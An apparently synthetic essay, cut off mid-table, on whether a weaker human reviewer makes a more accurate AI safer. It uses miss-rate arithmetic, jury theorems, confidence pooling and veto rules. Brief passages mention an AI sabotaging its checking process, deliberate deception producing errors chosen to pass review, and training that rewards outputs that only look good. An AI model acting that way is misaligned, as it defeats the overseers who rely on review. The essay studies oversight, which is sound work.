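# Whether a weaker human check adds safety value over a more capable AI system

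## The argument for a second, weaker check

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person can object to, stop or change what an AI system proposes, before or after the system acts. A radiologist who confirms a program's reading of a scan is a human check, and so is a programmer who approves a coding agent's proposed changes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which aims to give research on oversight a common foundation, treats it as one safety layer within a larger system of risk management, because no overseer can deal with every risk.

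Human review of an AI system is easy to defend when the person knows more than the system. On a growing number of tasks, however, the system is now more accurate than the person reviewing it. The usual defence of review in these cases is that even a weaker reviewer makes the pair safer than the system alone, provided that the person and the system make different mistakes.

### Multiplying the misses

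Suppose an AI system misses 30% of the hazards in a laboratory, and a person doing the same job misses 20%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that whether one misses a particular hazard does not change the probability that the other misses it. The share of hazards that both miss is then 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6%, which is lower than the share either misses alone.

The figures come from *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026), which uses them for almost the opposite purpose. Another group had tested how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards and concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70%. Radpour replied that a mediocre AI can still be useful as a second check on a competent but fallible human. The AI is the weaker check in that argument, so Radpour measures the gain over the human alone. But multiplication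 gives the same product in either order, so the same figures also give the gain over the AI alone, which the last column below adds to Radpour's three cases.

| Case | Human misses | AI misses | Both miss, if independent | Gain over the human alone | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% | 12 points | 32 points |
| Average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% | 14 points | 24 points |
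| Tired human on a night shift | 50% | 30% | 15% | 35 points | 15 points |

In the night-shift case, the person is already the weaker judge. The AI misses 30% of hazards, and adding a person who misses half of all hazards still cuts the share that gets past both to 15%.

If a person's errors are independent of the AI's, a person who catches 30% of errors will catch 30% of the AI's, however few there are. An AI that fails once in a thousand cases would fail 0.7 times in a thousand with that person checking its work. The absolute gain shrinks as the AI improves but never reaches zero, so the case for the human check seems to hold however much AI improves.

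This argument depends on the AI and the person missing hazards independently. The two miss rates alone give only a range for the share of hazards that both miss. In the night-shift case, that share could be as low as zero, if the person sees everything the AI overlooks, or as high as 30%, if the person overlooks all of it too and so adds nothing. The 15% in the table lies between these, and choosing it requires a justification beyond the miss rates. Radpour argues that a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency, so it should miss different things than a person does. Radpour also grants that the most dangerous situation arises when the errors become correlated, for instance because people defer uncritically to a wrong AI.

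### The Swiss cheese picture

The Swiss cheese model, which is older than the debate about AI, is a famous illustration of the same reasoning. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes the defences of a hazardous technology (alarms, automatic shutdowns, operators, procedures) as slices of cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports that Reason, a psychologist, and the engineer John Wreathall drew the first version of the model in 1987, and that the cheese image came later from the air-safety investigator Rob Lee. Wreathall contributed the nuclear industry's principle of defence in depth, which is to put several protections in the way of the same accident.

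AI safety has adopted both the principle of layered defence and the Swiss cheese model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" and mentions the model by name. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much depends on the layers being independent. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and likewise points out that multiplying the failure rates needs correcting wherever failures aren't independent.

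The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, objected in 2011 that the Swiss cheese model simply assumes its barriers are independent. Some accounts of the model do invite that reading. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005), for example, describes holes that open and close at random. Reason was more careful, writing in the same article that presents the model that mishaps are "far from being random" and fall into recurrent patterns, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. Reason also describes latent conditions, such as understaffing or alarms that nobody trusts, which lie dormant in an organisation for years. Such conditions can plausibly open holes in several barriers at once.

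Perneger also asked 85 people who knew the Swiss cheese model well how to use it to make health care safer. Of these, 89% chose plugging a hole, and only 32% chose adding a slice. A human check on a capable AI adds a slice with many holes. It can still be useful, but only if it catches errors that the AI misses.

### Catches and false alarms

To say where a slice is solid, one has to look at the two judges case by case. There are four possibilities.

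| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Both right | False alarm: the person objects to a correct output |
| **AI wrong** | Catch: the person spots the AI's error | Joint failure: the error gets through |

We can calculate two rates from this table. The conditional catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the person catches, or catches divided by the bottom-row total. The false alarm rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the person wrongly objects to, or false alarms divided by the top-row total. If a question has more than two possible answers, the joint-failure cell may include cases where the person and the AI give different wrong answers. Their disagreement is still a useful warning in those cases.

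In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of all cases in which only the person is right the "opportunity" and the share in which only the AI is right the "risk". The person's accuracy minus the AI's equals the opportunity minus the risk, because cases in which both are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference. The person is therefore the weaker judge exactly when the risk is larger than the opportunity. Following the person at every disagreement would then introduce more errors than it corrected, even if many of the person's objections were sound.

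The conditional catch rate, which is the share of an AI's errors that a person catches, is easy to confuse with the share of errors the person catches when working alone. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and the person checking its work catches 30% of errors when tested alone. If the errors the person misses are independent of the errors the AI makes, the person catches 30 of the 100 and misses 70. If the conditional catch rate is only 5%, the person misses 95.

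Both can be true of people with identical test scores. Imagine 1,000 hazards, of which the AI finds 900 and misses 100:

| | Person finds, of the AI's 900 finds | Person finds, of the AI's 100 misses | Person's score alone | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 270 | 30 | 300 of 1,000 | 70 |
| Overlapping errors | 295 | 5 | 300 of 1,000 | 95 |

The person whose errors overlap with the AI's finds the conspicuous hazards, which the AI also finds. Testing that person alone, however long, would not reveal the overlap, so the test has to use hazards the AI missed. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes the joint failure rate as the product of the two error rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the errors occur together. With overlapping errors, the joint failure rate is 7% plus 2.5%, or 9.5%.

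A human check also produces false alarms. Suppose the same inspection covers 9,000 safe situations that the AI correctly passes, and the person objects to 2% of them. Someone then has to sort through 180 false alarms, which is six for every real catch if errors are independent and 36 if they overlap. Radpour regards a false positive as "an operational friction" and a missed hazard as a catastrophe. That seems fair for an AI whose warning makes a scientist take a second look at the bench. It applies less well to a person reviewing a more accurate system, because the person's mistaken objection may delay a correct diagnosis or cancel a necessary repair.

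### Better than what?

Claims that a human and an AI "work better together" can refer to quite different comparisons.

The most common comparison is between the human-AI pair and the human alone. Radpour's published gains are of this type, and so is a clinical study that Radpour cites, in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. A hospital can use this comparison to decide whether to buy the AI, but not whether to keep the human. If an AI finds 95% of hazards and a person finds 60%, all of which the AI also finds, the pair outperforms the person by 35 percentage points but does no better than the AI alone.

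Measuring what the person adds requires comparing the human-AI pair with the AI alone. The results of this comparison are often less favorable. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who could see an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode estimates of 95%. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a study in which pairing radiologists with a highly capable tool brought no measurable improvement. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex reasoning tasks in medicine, AI systems alone can outperform people with access to the same systems.

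The comparison people most often omit is between adding a human reviewer to the AI and adding some other safeguard. Human review takes time and money, and the same budget might buy a second AI model from a different developer, or a conventional program that tests code for known faults. Ghanem thinks the strongest objection to the usual case for oversight is that it establishes a need for *independent* assurance, not *human* assurance. People do offer some independence, since Shi and colleagues found that human errors overlapped less with a model's errors than a second model's did. Separate catch rates are not enough to choose between the two, though. If a second model catches 20 of an AI's 100 errors and a person catches five, the model looks like the better purchase, but the person may still be worth paying for if neither model can detect those five.

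### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain, Rory Greig and Rohin Shah applied the idea to the oversight of advanced AI in a December 2024 post, *Human-AI Complementarity*. Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone, so outperforming the human is not enough. *Human-AI Complementarity*, the longer Google DeepMind paper (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), reports an example from fact-checking: the AI was 87.7% accurate, individual people were 75.1% accurate, and a combination reached 91.3%.

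Jain and colleagues give three reasons to expect that people will stay useful even when AI judges are superior overall. First, people may keep some abilities that AI lacks, and AI may keep odd weaknesses that people do not share. Second, human values change, and people are the ones who can confirm what they want. Third, a future AI might sabotage the checking process, and its developers could not then rely on similar AI systems to report it. The multiplication argument directly supports only the first reason. Deciding what counts as an acceptable outcome is a different task from catching errors, and people may be needed for it however many errors they catch. On catching errors, Jain and colleagues concede that if AI alone consistently beats human-AI teams, "there is little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops".

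Adding a human check may improve results only slightly. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined human and AI judgement across a broad set of tasks and gained 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. The human check may also be unreliable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and lists "unjustified reliance on human oversight" among the ways the argument could fail. AI systems may produce more than people can read, and their errors are more likely to share a cause than those of human employees. Human reviewers are also prone to fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the outputs.

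*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, goes further and calls human review conceptually incoherent for many uses of general-purpose AI. When a system automates the analysis itself, checking it properly takes the time and expertise that the system was supposed to free up, so an organisation can't have both the savings and the scrutiny. That is probably too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer sometimes takes much less work than producing it, but the objection holds where checking takes at least as much work.

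### Four assumptions

For a weaker human check to make a capable AI safer in the way that the multiplication suggests, four things have to be true.

1. The person and the AI make separate errors. Different origins are a reason to hope for this, but Ghanem points out that independence belongs to a particular pair of judges and can disappear. A person who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view has already lost some of it.

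2. There is a usable rule for combining the two verdicts. When they disagree, somebody has to act without knowing who is right. The person might have a veto, which blocks the AI's action without putting another in its place, or an override, which substitutes the person's verdict for the AI's. Disagreement might instead trigger an escalation to a further and costlier examination. Each of these turns the same catches and false alarms into different outcomes.

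3. The catch rate holds up in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* makes the effect of oversight depend on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer is able to identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A person may meet all three conditions in an hour-long test with plenty of errors in it, and fail them in the sixth month of a job where the AI is nearly always right.

4. The errors are not chosen to defeat the check. Selected errors are those that remain, or that something picks out, because they pass review. Deliberate deception by an AI would produce them, but nothing so dramatic is necessary. Jain and colleagues warn that training on unreliable human feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good. If reviewers reject the 30 errors in every 100 that they can see, and training then removes errors of that kind, the reviewers' catch rate on what is left falls towards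 zero, although they are as skilled and attentive as before.

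## Jury theorems and the weight of a weaker vote

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first theorem on combining the verdicts of fallible judges in 1785. Laplace gave a formal proof in 1812, and the theorem was then forgotten until Duncan Black's work of 1958, according to Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. The "jury theorems" that followed relate how often a group is right to how often its members are. The basic result is discouraging for a person checking a more accurate AI, because if the two simply vote yes or no, the person's vote should never change the decision.

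### Condorcet's theorem

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) sets out the theorem's assumptions. Exactly one of two options is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. The voters choose independently, each with the same probability p of being right, and the simple majority wins. If p is above one half, the group's accuracy rises with its size and approaches certainty, but if p is below one half, larger groups do worse.

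If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. With five such judges, the majority is right in 83.7%. Majority accuracy approaches 100% faster with better judges, and thirteen who are each right 80% of the time are enough to pass 99%.

The theorem assumes equally accurate judges, though, and simple majority voting can reduce accuracy when they are unequal. Suppose an AI that is right 95% of the time votes alongside two people who are each right 70% of the time. The people outvote the AI in 11% of cases. They correct its error in 2.45% of cases and overturn its correct answer in 8.55%, so the group is right 88.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the AI alone. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes an extreme version due to Jacob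 Paroush, in which each new voter is better than chance but so much worse than the last that a huge group ends up no better than a coin toss.

### Weighting the votes

The remedy is to give better judges heavier votes. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) give the optimal weights for independent judges. A judge who is right with probability p should have a vote of weight ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of being right.

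Suppose some judges have voted yes and others no. If yes is correct, every yes-voter was right and every no-voter was wrong. Because the judges are independent, we can multiply their individual probabilities to find how likely these votes were. We then do the same assuming no is correct. Dividing the first product by the second leaves a factor of p/(1−p) for each yes-voter and the inverse for each no-voter, where p is that judge's probability of being right. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each yes-voter adds a weight of log(p/(1−p)) and each no-voter subtracts theirs. The likelier answer is therefore the one whose supporters have the larger total weight.

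A judge with 50% accuracy gets a weight of zero, one with 70% gets 0.85, and one with 95% gets 2.94. When the person at 70% disagrees with the AI at 95%, the AI's vote therefore prevails. For any two judges of unequal accuracy, the best rule is to follow the more accurate one, so the pair is right exactly as often as that judge alone.

This calculation is consistent with the multiplication of miss rates, by which the person catches 70% of the AI's errors. The multiplication counts an error as caught whenever at least one of the two judges is right, but a decision rule has to pick a side without knowing which judge is right. In every 1,000 cases, the person objects to 35 of the AI's errors and to 285 of its correct answers, and a yes-or-no vote alone gives no way to tell the two kinds of objection apart.

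Several people can outvote the AI if they all agree against it. Four people at 70% have a combined weight of 3.39, which beats 2.94. The number rises slowly as the AI improves, but the benefit of having the panel at all shrinks quickly:

| AI accuracy | AI's weight | Unanimous people (at 70%) needed to outvote it | Accuracy gained by adding that panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 4 | 0.43 points |
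| 99% | 4.60 | 6 | 0.045 points |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 9 | 0.002 points |

In the first row, the four people unanimously oppose the AI in about 2% of cases. They are right in 1.2% of all cases and wrong in 0.8%, so adding them raises accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

Weak votes are worth more when strong judges are evenly matched. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less than either strong member alone, but a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the two strong members decide when they agree, and a majority of the three weaker members decides when they don't. The same method would work with two AI models that are each right 95% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time. If all three err independently, the models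 disagree in 9.5% of cases, the person settles 70% of those correctly, and accuracy rises from 95% for one model alone to 96.9% for the group. The person adds much more here than in the two-judge case. This gain depends on the models failing separately, because the person isn't consulted when both make the same mistake.

In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove that adding two members to a group that decides by simple majority improves its decisions if the newcomers' two weights sum to more than the weight of the best existing member. They add members in pairs to keep the number odd and avoid ties. Two people who are right 60% and 65% of the time therefore improve a group whose members are all right 70% of the time, even though they lower its average accuracy. If two equally accurate people join an AI that is right 95% of the time, each must be right more than 81% of the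 time for the majority vote to be more accurate than the AI alone. For an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, each must be right more than 97% of the time.

All these weights require knowing how accurate the judges are. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that no single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies, so in practice they have to be estimated from track records. An AI that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of a perfect score on a test of 100 questions, and the formula gives a perfect score infinite weight, which no number of people could outvote. For short track records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the judge's score minus one half. But this can give the AI too little weight. An AI with a perfect score gets 0.5 and each person at 70% gets 0.2, so three people can overrule it. If the AI's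 true accuracy is 95%, three unanimous objectors are right only 40% of the time.

The two-judge result also assumes that the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Shapley and Grofman note that if they aren't, the less likely answer should need more than a bare weighted majority, though each judge's weight stays the same. The starting odds act like one more vote, which can make the person's vote decisive. Suppose that 8% of the situations in a laboratory are hazardous, and that the AI and the person are each as accurate on hazardous situations as on safe ones. The starting odds then add a weight of ln(92/8) = 2.44 to "safe", which nearly cancels the weight of 2.94 for a warning from the AI. If the person sees no hazard, their vote and the starting odds together outweigh the warning, and the best rule is to dismiss it.

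Under this rule, total errors fall from 5% to 4.1%, but missed hazards rise from 4 to 27 in every 1,000 situations, because the person's input leads the pair to drop correct warnings as well as false ones. The laboratory becomes more dangerous even though the pair is more accurate. Counting all errors equally is therefore the wrong goal here, and the best rule changes when missed hazards are weighted more heavily than false alarms.

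### What a disagreement reveals

An objection that should not change the decision can still be informative. For the AI at 95% and the person at 70%, 1,000 cases divide as follows if their errors are independent:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 665 | 285 |
| **AI wrong** | 35 | 15 |

The person and the AI disagree in 320 cases, and the AI is wrong in 35 of these, or about 11%. They agree in the other 680, and the AI is wrong in 15 of these, or about 2%. Without the person's answers, we would put the chance of an AI error at 5% in every case. The disagreements make up about a third of the cases but contain 70% of the AI's errors, so an organisation that can examine some cases more closely can start with those.

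If a person is right 70% of the time, their objection multiplies the odds that the AI is wrong by their odds of being right, 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. This factor stays the same as the AI improves, so an objection raises the chance of error by fewer percentage points. If the AI is right 99% of the time, an objection raises the chance that it is wrong from 1% to 2.3%. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.23%, so about one objection in 430 would identify an error.

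### Confidence

So far each judge has had one weight for all cases, but the reliability of an AI that is right 95% of the time overall usually varies from case to case. Suppose it is right 99% of the time on nine tenths of cases and 59% of the time on the remaining tenth, and that it reports which cases are in each group. On the uncertain tenth, its weight is only 0.36. A person who is still right 70% of the time on those cases has the heavier vote, and following the person on them raises overall accuracy from 95% to 96.1%. If those cases are also difficult for people, and the person's accuracy on them drops below 59%, following the person does not improve accuracy.

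In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied how pairs of people use confidence. Participants saw two brief displays of striped patches, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast, and each person chose which display it was in. If the two disagreed, they discussed it and made a joint decision. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how sharply their choices responded to the difference in contrast.

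The model that best fitted the results implies a threshold below which a weaker partner makes the pair perform worse than its stronger member would alone. In this model, each person's impression is the true difference in contrast plus random noise, and sensitivity s is inversely proportional to the size of the noise. Each person's confidence is their impression divided by the size of their own noise. The pair adds the two confidences, with opposite signs if they favour different displays, and chooses the display that the sum favours.

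After the division, each confidence contains one unit of noise, and the sum of two independent confidences contains √2 units. The signal in the sum is proportional to s₁ + s₂, so the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. The pair is more sensitive than its better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better member's. Below that, the weaker member adds as much noise as the stronger one but too little signal to make up for it.

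The experimental results were broadly consistent with this. In 15 pairs with similar sensitivities, the pair outperformed its better member. In a second experiment with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly degraded the image for one participant on some trials. The benefit vanished when the two were unequal, and most pairs below the 41% ratio did worse than their better member. In a third experiment, participants could share their choices but not discuss them, and the pairs did no better than their better member even though they learned the right answer after every trial. In a fourth, participants could discuss their choices but were not told the right answers, and the benefit returned. Pairs benefited from communicating their confidence case by case, and a record of who was usually right did not replace this.

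On a task of this kind with a fixed difficulty, the example pair's accuracies of 95% and 70% correspond to a sensitivity ratio of 32%, which is below the threshold. Adding up their confidences would lower the AI's accuracy from 95% to about 93.7%. A partner would need to be more than 75% accurate to help an AI that is 95% accurate, and more than 90% accurate to help one that is 99.9% accurate.

This limit applies only to one way of pooling. If the partners could share their raw impressions and how noisy those impressions are, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better member's. The AI and the person would then reach about 95.8%. A computer that records both judges' confidence and learns how far to trust each could come close to this, but two parties who talk it over and take each other's confidence at face value would not.

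Confidence can also mislead. In a 2012 study, the psychologist Asher Koriat took the answer of the more confident of two people on each trial, and obtained the benefit of combining their judgements without any discussion between them (abstract reproduced in Bownds 2012). On questions that most participants got wrong, the same rule did worse than the better individual. Koriat attributes this to confidence tracking how widely other people would share a judgement rather than whether it is true. A human check that relies on confidence would therefore be least useful on errors that everyone finds plausible.

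Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, added correlated errors to the picture. They had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, and derived a condition for when a human and a machine make a good pair. Write h and m for the strength of the human's and the machine's signals relative to the noise, and ρ for the correlation between them. The strength r of the best combination is given by

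r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²).

For two equally strong machines, this reduces to r² = 2m²/(1 + ρ), with ρ now the correlation between the machines, and likewise for two humans. Steyvers and colleagues speak of complementarity when the mixed pair beats both a pair of machines and a pair of humans, which is harder than beating the AI alone. A mixed pair with a weaker human can still do this because machines correlate more strongly with each other (0.71 in their main analysis) than with humans (0.33). Even so, the mixed pair won only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences. Under the formula, the human's signal must be at least 72% as strong as the machine's with those correlations, and still 41% as strong if human and machine are uncorrelated.

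We can use the same formula to find when adding the person improves on the AI alone. Subtracting m² from r² leaves (h − ρm)²/(1 − ρ²), which is zero when the ratio of the two strengths, h/m, equals the correlation. For the AI at 95% and the person at 70%, that ratio is 0.32. If the correlation between them were 0.33, even a perfect combination of their confidences would gain practically nothing. When the ratio is below the correlation, the best combination gives the person's opinion a negative weight to subtract noise that the two share. This can improve accuracy, but it is hardly what people mean by human oversight.

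Confidence ratings improved accuracy in these tests. On the most distorted images, combining only the answers of a person and a machine gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence ratings (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6%, adding the machine's confidence scores instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested the weaker-human case directly. Neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 had to tell real research abstracts from copies with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate, yet adding a human improved every combination of models. When the researchers discarded the confidence ratings, adding a human no longer reliably helped, as expected from the two-judge result. They had deliberately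 chosen models only a little better than the experts, because a much better partner may leave the human nothing to add. Current models are far stronger than Llama 2, so the study shows that the mechanism works when the gap is small but provides little evidence about large gaps.

### When the votes are not independent

The two-judge result holds under any pattern of correlation, because the more accurate judge is always right in more of the disagreements. For example, a person who catches every error made by a 95% accurate AI could still be only 70% accurate, because they also object to many correct answers. The two would disagree in 35% of cases, and the AI would be right in six out of seven of these, so catching every error is not enough to justify following the person.

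How informative an objection is, however, depends heavily on how correlated the person's errors are with the AI's. An objection is evidence against the AI only if the person objects to its errors more often than to its correct answers, meaning the conditional catch rate exceeds the false alarm rate. For the example pair, the two rates are equal at about 28%. If the person's errors overlap with the AI's so much that the person catches only 20% of its mistakes, an objection lowers the chance that the AI is wrong from 5% to under 4%.

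In the 1990s, the political scientist Krishna Ladha did much of the early work on correlated votes in larger groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann credit Ladha with showing that shared information correlates people's votes even when they never influence each other. Ladha also proved versions of the jury theorem that hold when votes are somewhat correlated, provided the average correlation between pairs of voters is low enough.

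*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a simple model of how such correlations might arise. Each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². For example, if three judges who are each right 70% of the time copy the leader half the time, the correlation is 0.25. Their majority is then right 74.2% of the time instead of 78.4%, which halves the gain from voting. It would also take eight such judges, rather than four independent ones, to outvote the AI, which is right 95% of the time.

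The opinion leader could also be the AI. A person who adopts its answer half the time, and otherwise judges alone at 70%, scores 82.5% and so looks like a better judge. But their conditional catch rate falls from 70% to 35%. They object less often, though each objection is as strong a piece of evidence as before, since they object only when judging alone. Their approval is weaker evidence, because the AI is wrong in 3.9% of the cases where the two agree, up from 2.2%.

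Correlation can also help. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If the other two are each right with a high probability, say 90%, each voter is right 60% of the time overall. Three independent voters at 60% would reach 64.8% by majority, but these reach 81% because their errors tend not to coincide. If all three agree, they are all wrong. The case is artificial, but it explains why a designer would look for a human check that tends to fail where the AI does not, rather than one that fails at random.

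Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that independence is ever a reasonable assumption about people who face the same problem. They imagine a government asking its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. Even if the advisers don't talk to each other, they read the same figures and use the same theories. If bank balance sheets look healthier than they are, most sensible advisers will make the same mistake.

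Condorcet's theorem requires advisers to be independent and competent (more likely to be right than wrong) at the same time. Averaged over all problems, they are competent but not independent, because they share evidence and theories. On a single problem, given the evidence and theories they share, their remaining differences may well be independent. But if the evidence is misleading, each adviser is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera.

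The theorem they prove in its place assumes only that easy problems are at least as common as equally misleading ones. For instance, problems that a person gets right 80% of the time must be at least as common as problems they get right 20% of the time. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones under this assumption, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on five problems out of six and 20% of the time on the sixth, which again averages to 70%. A majority vote among three people is right 76.4% of the time. A majority vote among a million is right only 83.3% of the time, because it gets every misleading problem wrong.

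This invalidates the head counts for outvoting an AI. With independent votes, enough people could overrule any AI that is less than perfectly accurate. But if people's errors come from misleading problems, their unanimous agreement is never stronger evidence than the odds that the problem is not misleading, which here are five to one. An AI that is right 95% of the time, and is not misled by the same problems, has odds of 19 to one of being right. Even if a million people unanimously objected, the chance that the AI was wrong would be only 21%.

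A reviewer with different evidence would help more than additional reviewers. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that votes often depend on the truth only through one shared body of evidence, arguably in every court case and in many expert panels. People who check an AI by reading its summary of a case likewise share their evidence, both with each other and with the AI. Someone who examines the patient or inspects the equipment has other evidence, and can see what the summary left out even if they are a less accurate judge overall.

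## Veto, override and escalation rules

A person who is less accurate than the AI should win a disagreement with it only when one of the two possible errors would do more harm than the other. In practice, the difference is often large. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete files that it takes to be unused. If it is wrong and nobody objects, a company may lose a month of records, whereas a mistaken objection leaves the company paying for some disk space it doesn't need. The person could be worth listening to here even if most of their objections are mistaken.

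Take the person who is right 70% of the time and the AI that is right 95% of the time. In 1,000 cases, the person objects to 35 of the AI's errors and 285 of its correct answers. If an objection simply stops the action, the company avoids 35 harmful actions and loses 285 useful ones. It comes out ahead if a harmful action costs more than 285/35, or about 8.1, times what a useful one brings in. So a person whose vote should never count may still deserve a veto. (In terms of log-odds weights, the unequal costs act as an extra vote for stopping.)

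### Screens in series and in parallel

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways of arranging fallible judges who accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, the judges are in series, and a project goes ahead only if every judge approves it. In a polyarchy, they are in parallel, and one approval is enough. A human veto over an AI's proposals puts the human and the AI in series.

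A shorter version, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), gives the formulas for two equally good judges who err independently. Each approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂. In series, a good project needs two approvals and gets them with probability p₁². In parallel, it fails only if both judges reject it, so it goes ahead with probability p₁(2 − p₁). The same formulas with p₂ apply to bad projects. If each judge approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, the results are:

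| | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 20% |
| Two in series | 81% | 4% |
| Two in parallel | 99% | 36% |

The two arrangements give the same result whenever the judges agree. They differ only on split decisions, which the series arrangement rejects and the parallel one accepts. Series is therefore better if projects with a split decision lose money on average. Writing α for the share of projects that are good, x₁ for the gain from a good project and x₂ for the loss from a bad one, series is better when

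(1 − α) x₂ p₂(1 − p₂) > α x₁ p₁(1 − p₁).

If half of all projects are good, the judges in the table should work in series as long as a bad project loses more than 0.56 times what a good one gains. If 99% are good, a bad project has to lose more than 56 times what a good one gains. A capable AI's proposals are mostly good, which makes it harder to justify a second approval.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also account for the cost of evaluating projects. A committee that requires unanimity accepts the same projects as a hierarchy, but every committee member has to examine every project, while the second judge in a hierarchy examines only those the first has approved. Their condition for unanimity also implies that each further veto is harder to justify than the last. With the judges in the table, and with good and bad projects equally common, a third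 required approval is worthwhile only if the loss from a bad project is more than 2.5 times the gain from a good one. A fourth is worthwhile only if the loss is more than 11 times the gain.

A study of chest X-rays shows the same trade-off with a real AI and a weaker human reader. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, had a commercial AI system and one emergency physician separately check X-rays of 920 patients for eight kinds of abnormality, and used CT scans to establish the truth. They then worked out what two simple rules would have done:

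| | Abnormalities detected | Absent abnormalities correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.0% | 97.0% |
| Both must clear the patient | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Clearance from either is enough | 45.0% | 99.5% |

These figures imply that the physician alone detected 62% of abnormalities and correctly ruled out 92.5%, both lower than the AI's rates. A rule that both must clear the patient would have found about 210 more of the 1,232 abnormalities than the AI alone, but also raised about 430 more false alarms. Most hospitals would probably accept two false alarms for each additional abnormality found if the abnormality were a collapsed lung. The ratio would be worse in ordinary use, where abnormalities are less common than among these patients, three quarters of whom had at least one. The physician also worked without the patients' histories, and might have read more accurately with them.

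### When a veto pays

An AI and the person checking it are rarely equally accurate, so a more general rule is useful. Suppose the AI proposes an action in every case and is wrong at rate e. The person catches a share c of its errors (the conditional catch rate) and objects to a share f of its correct proposals (the false alarm rate). Let L be the loss when a wrong action goes ahead and B the benefit when a correct one does, both compared with doing nothing.

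In an average case, the veto saves e × c × L, because the AI has to be wrong and the person has to notice. It costs (1 − e) × f × B, because the AI has to be right and the person has to object anyway. The veto therefore pays when

e × c × L > (1 − e) × f × B.

At the break-even point, L/B equals the number of correct actions blocked for each error caught. The table gives two examples, with counts per 100,000 cases.

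| | Errors caught | Correct actions blocked | Break-even L/B |
|---|---|---|---|
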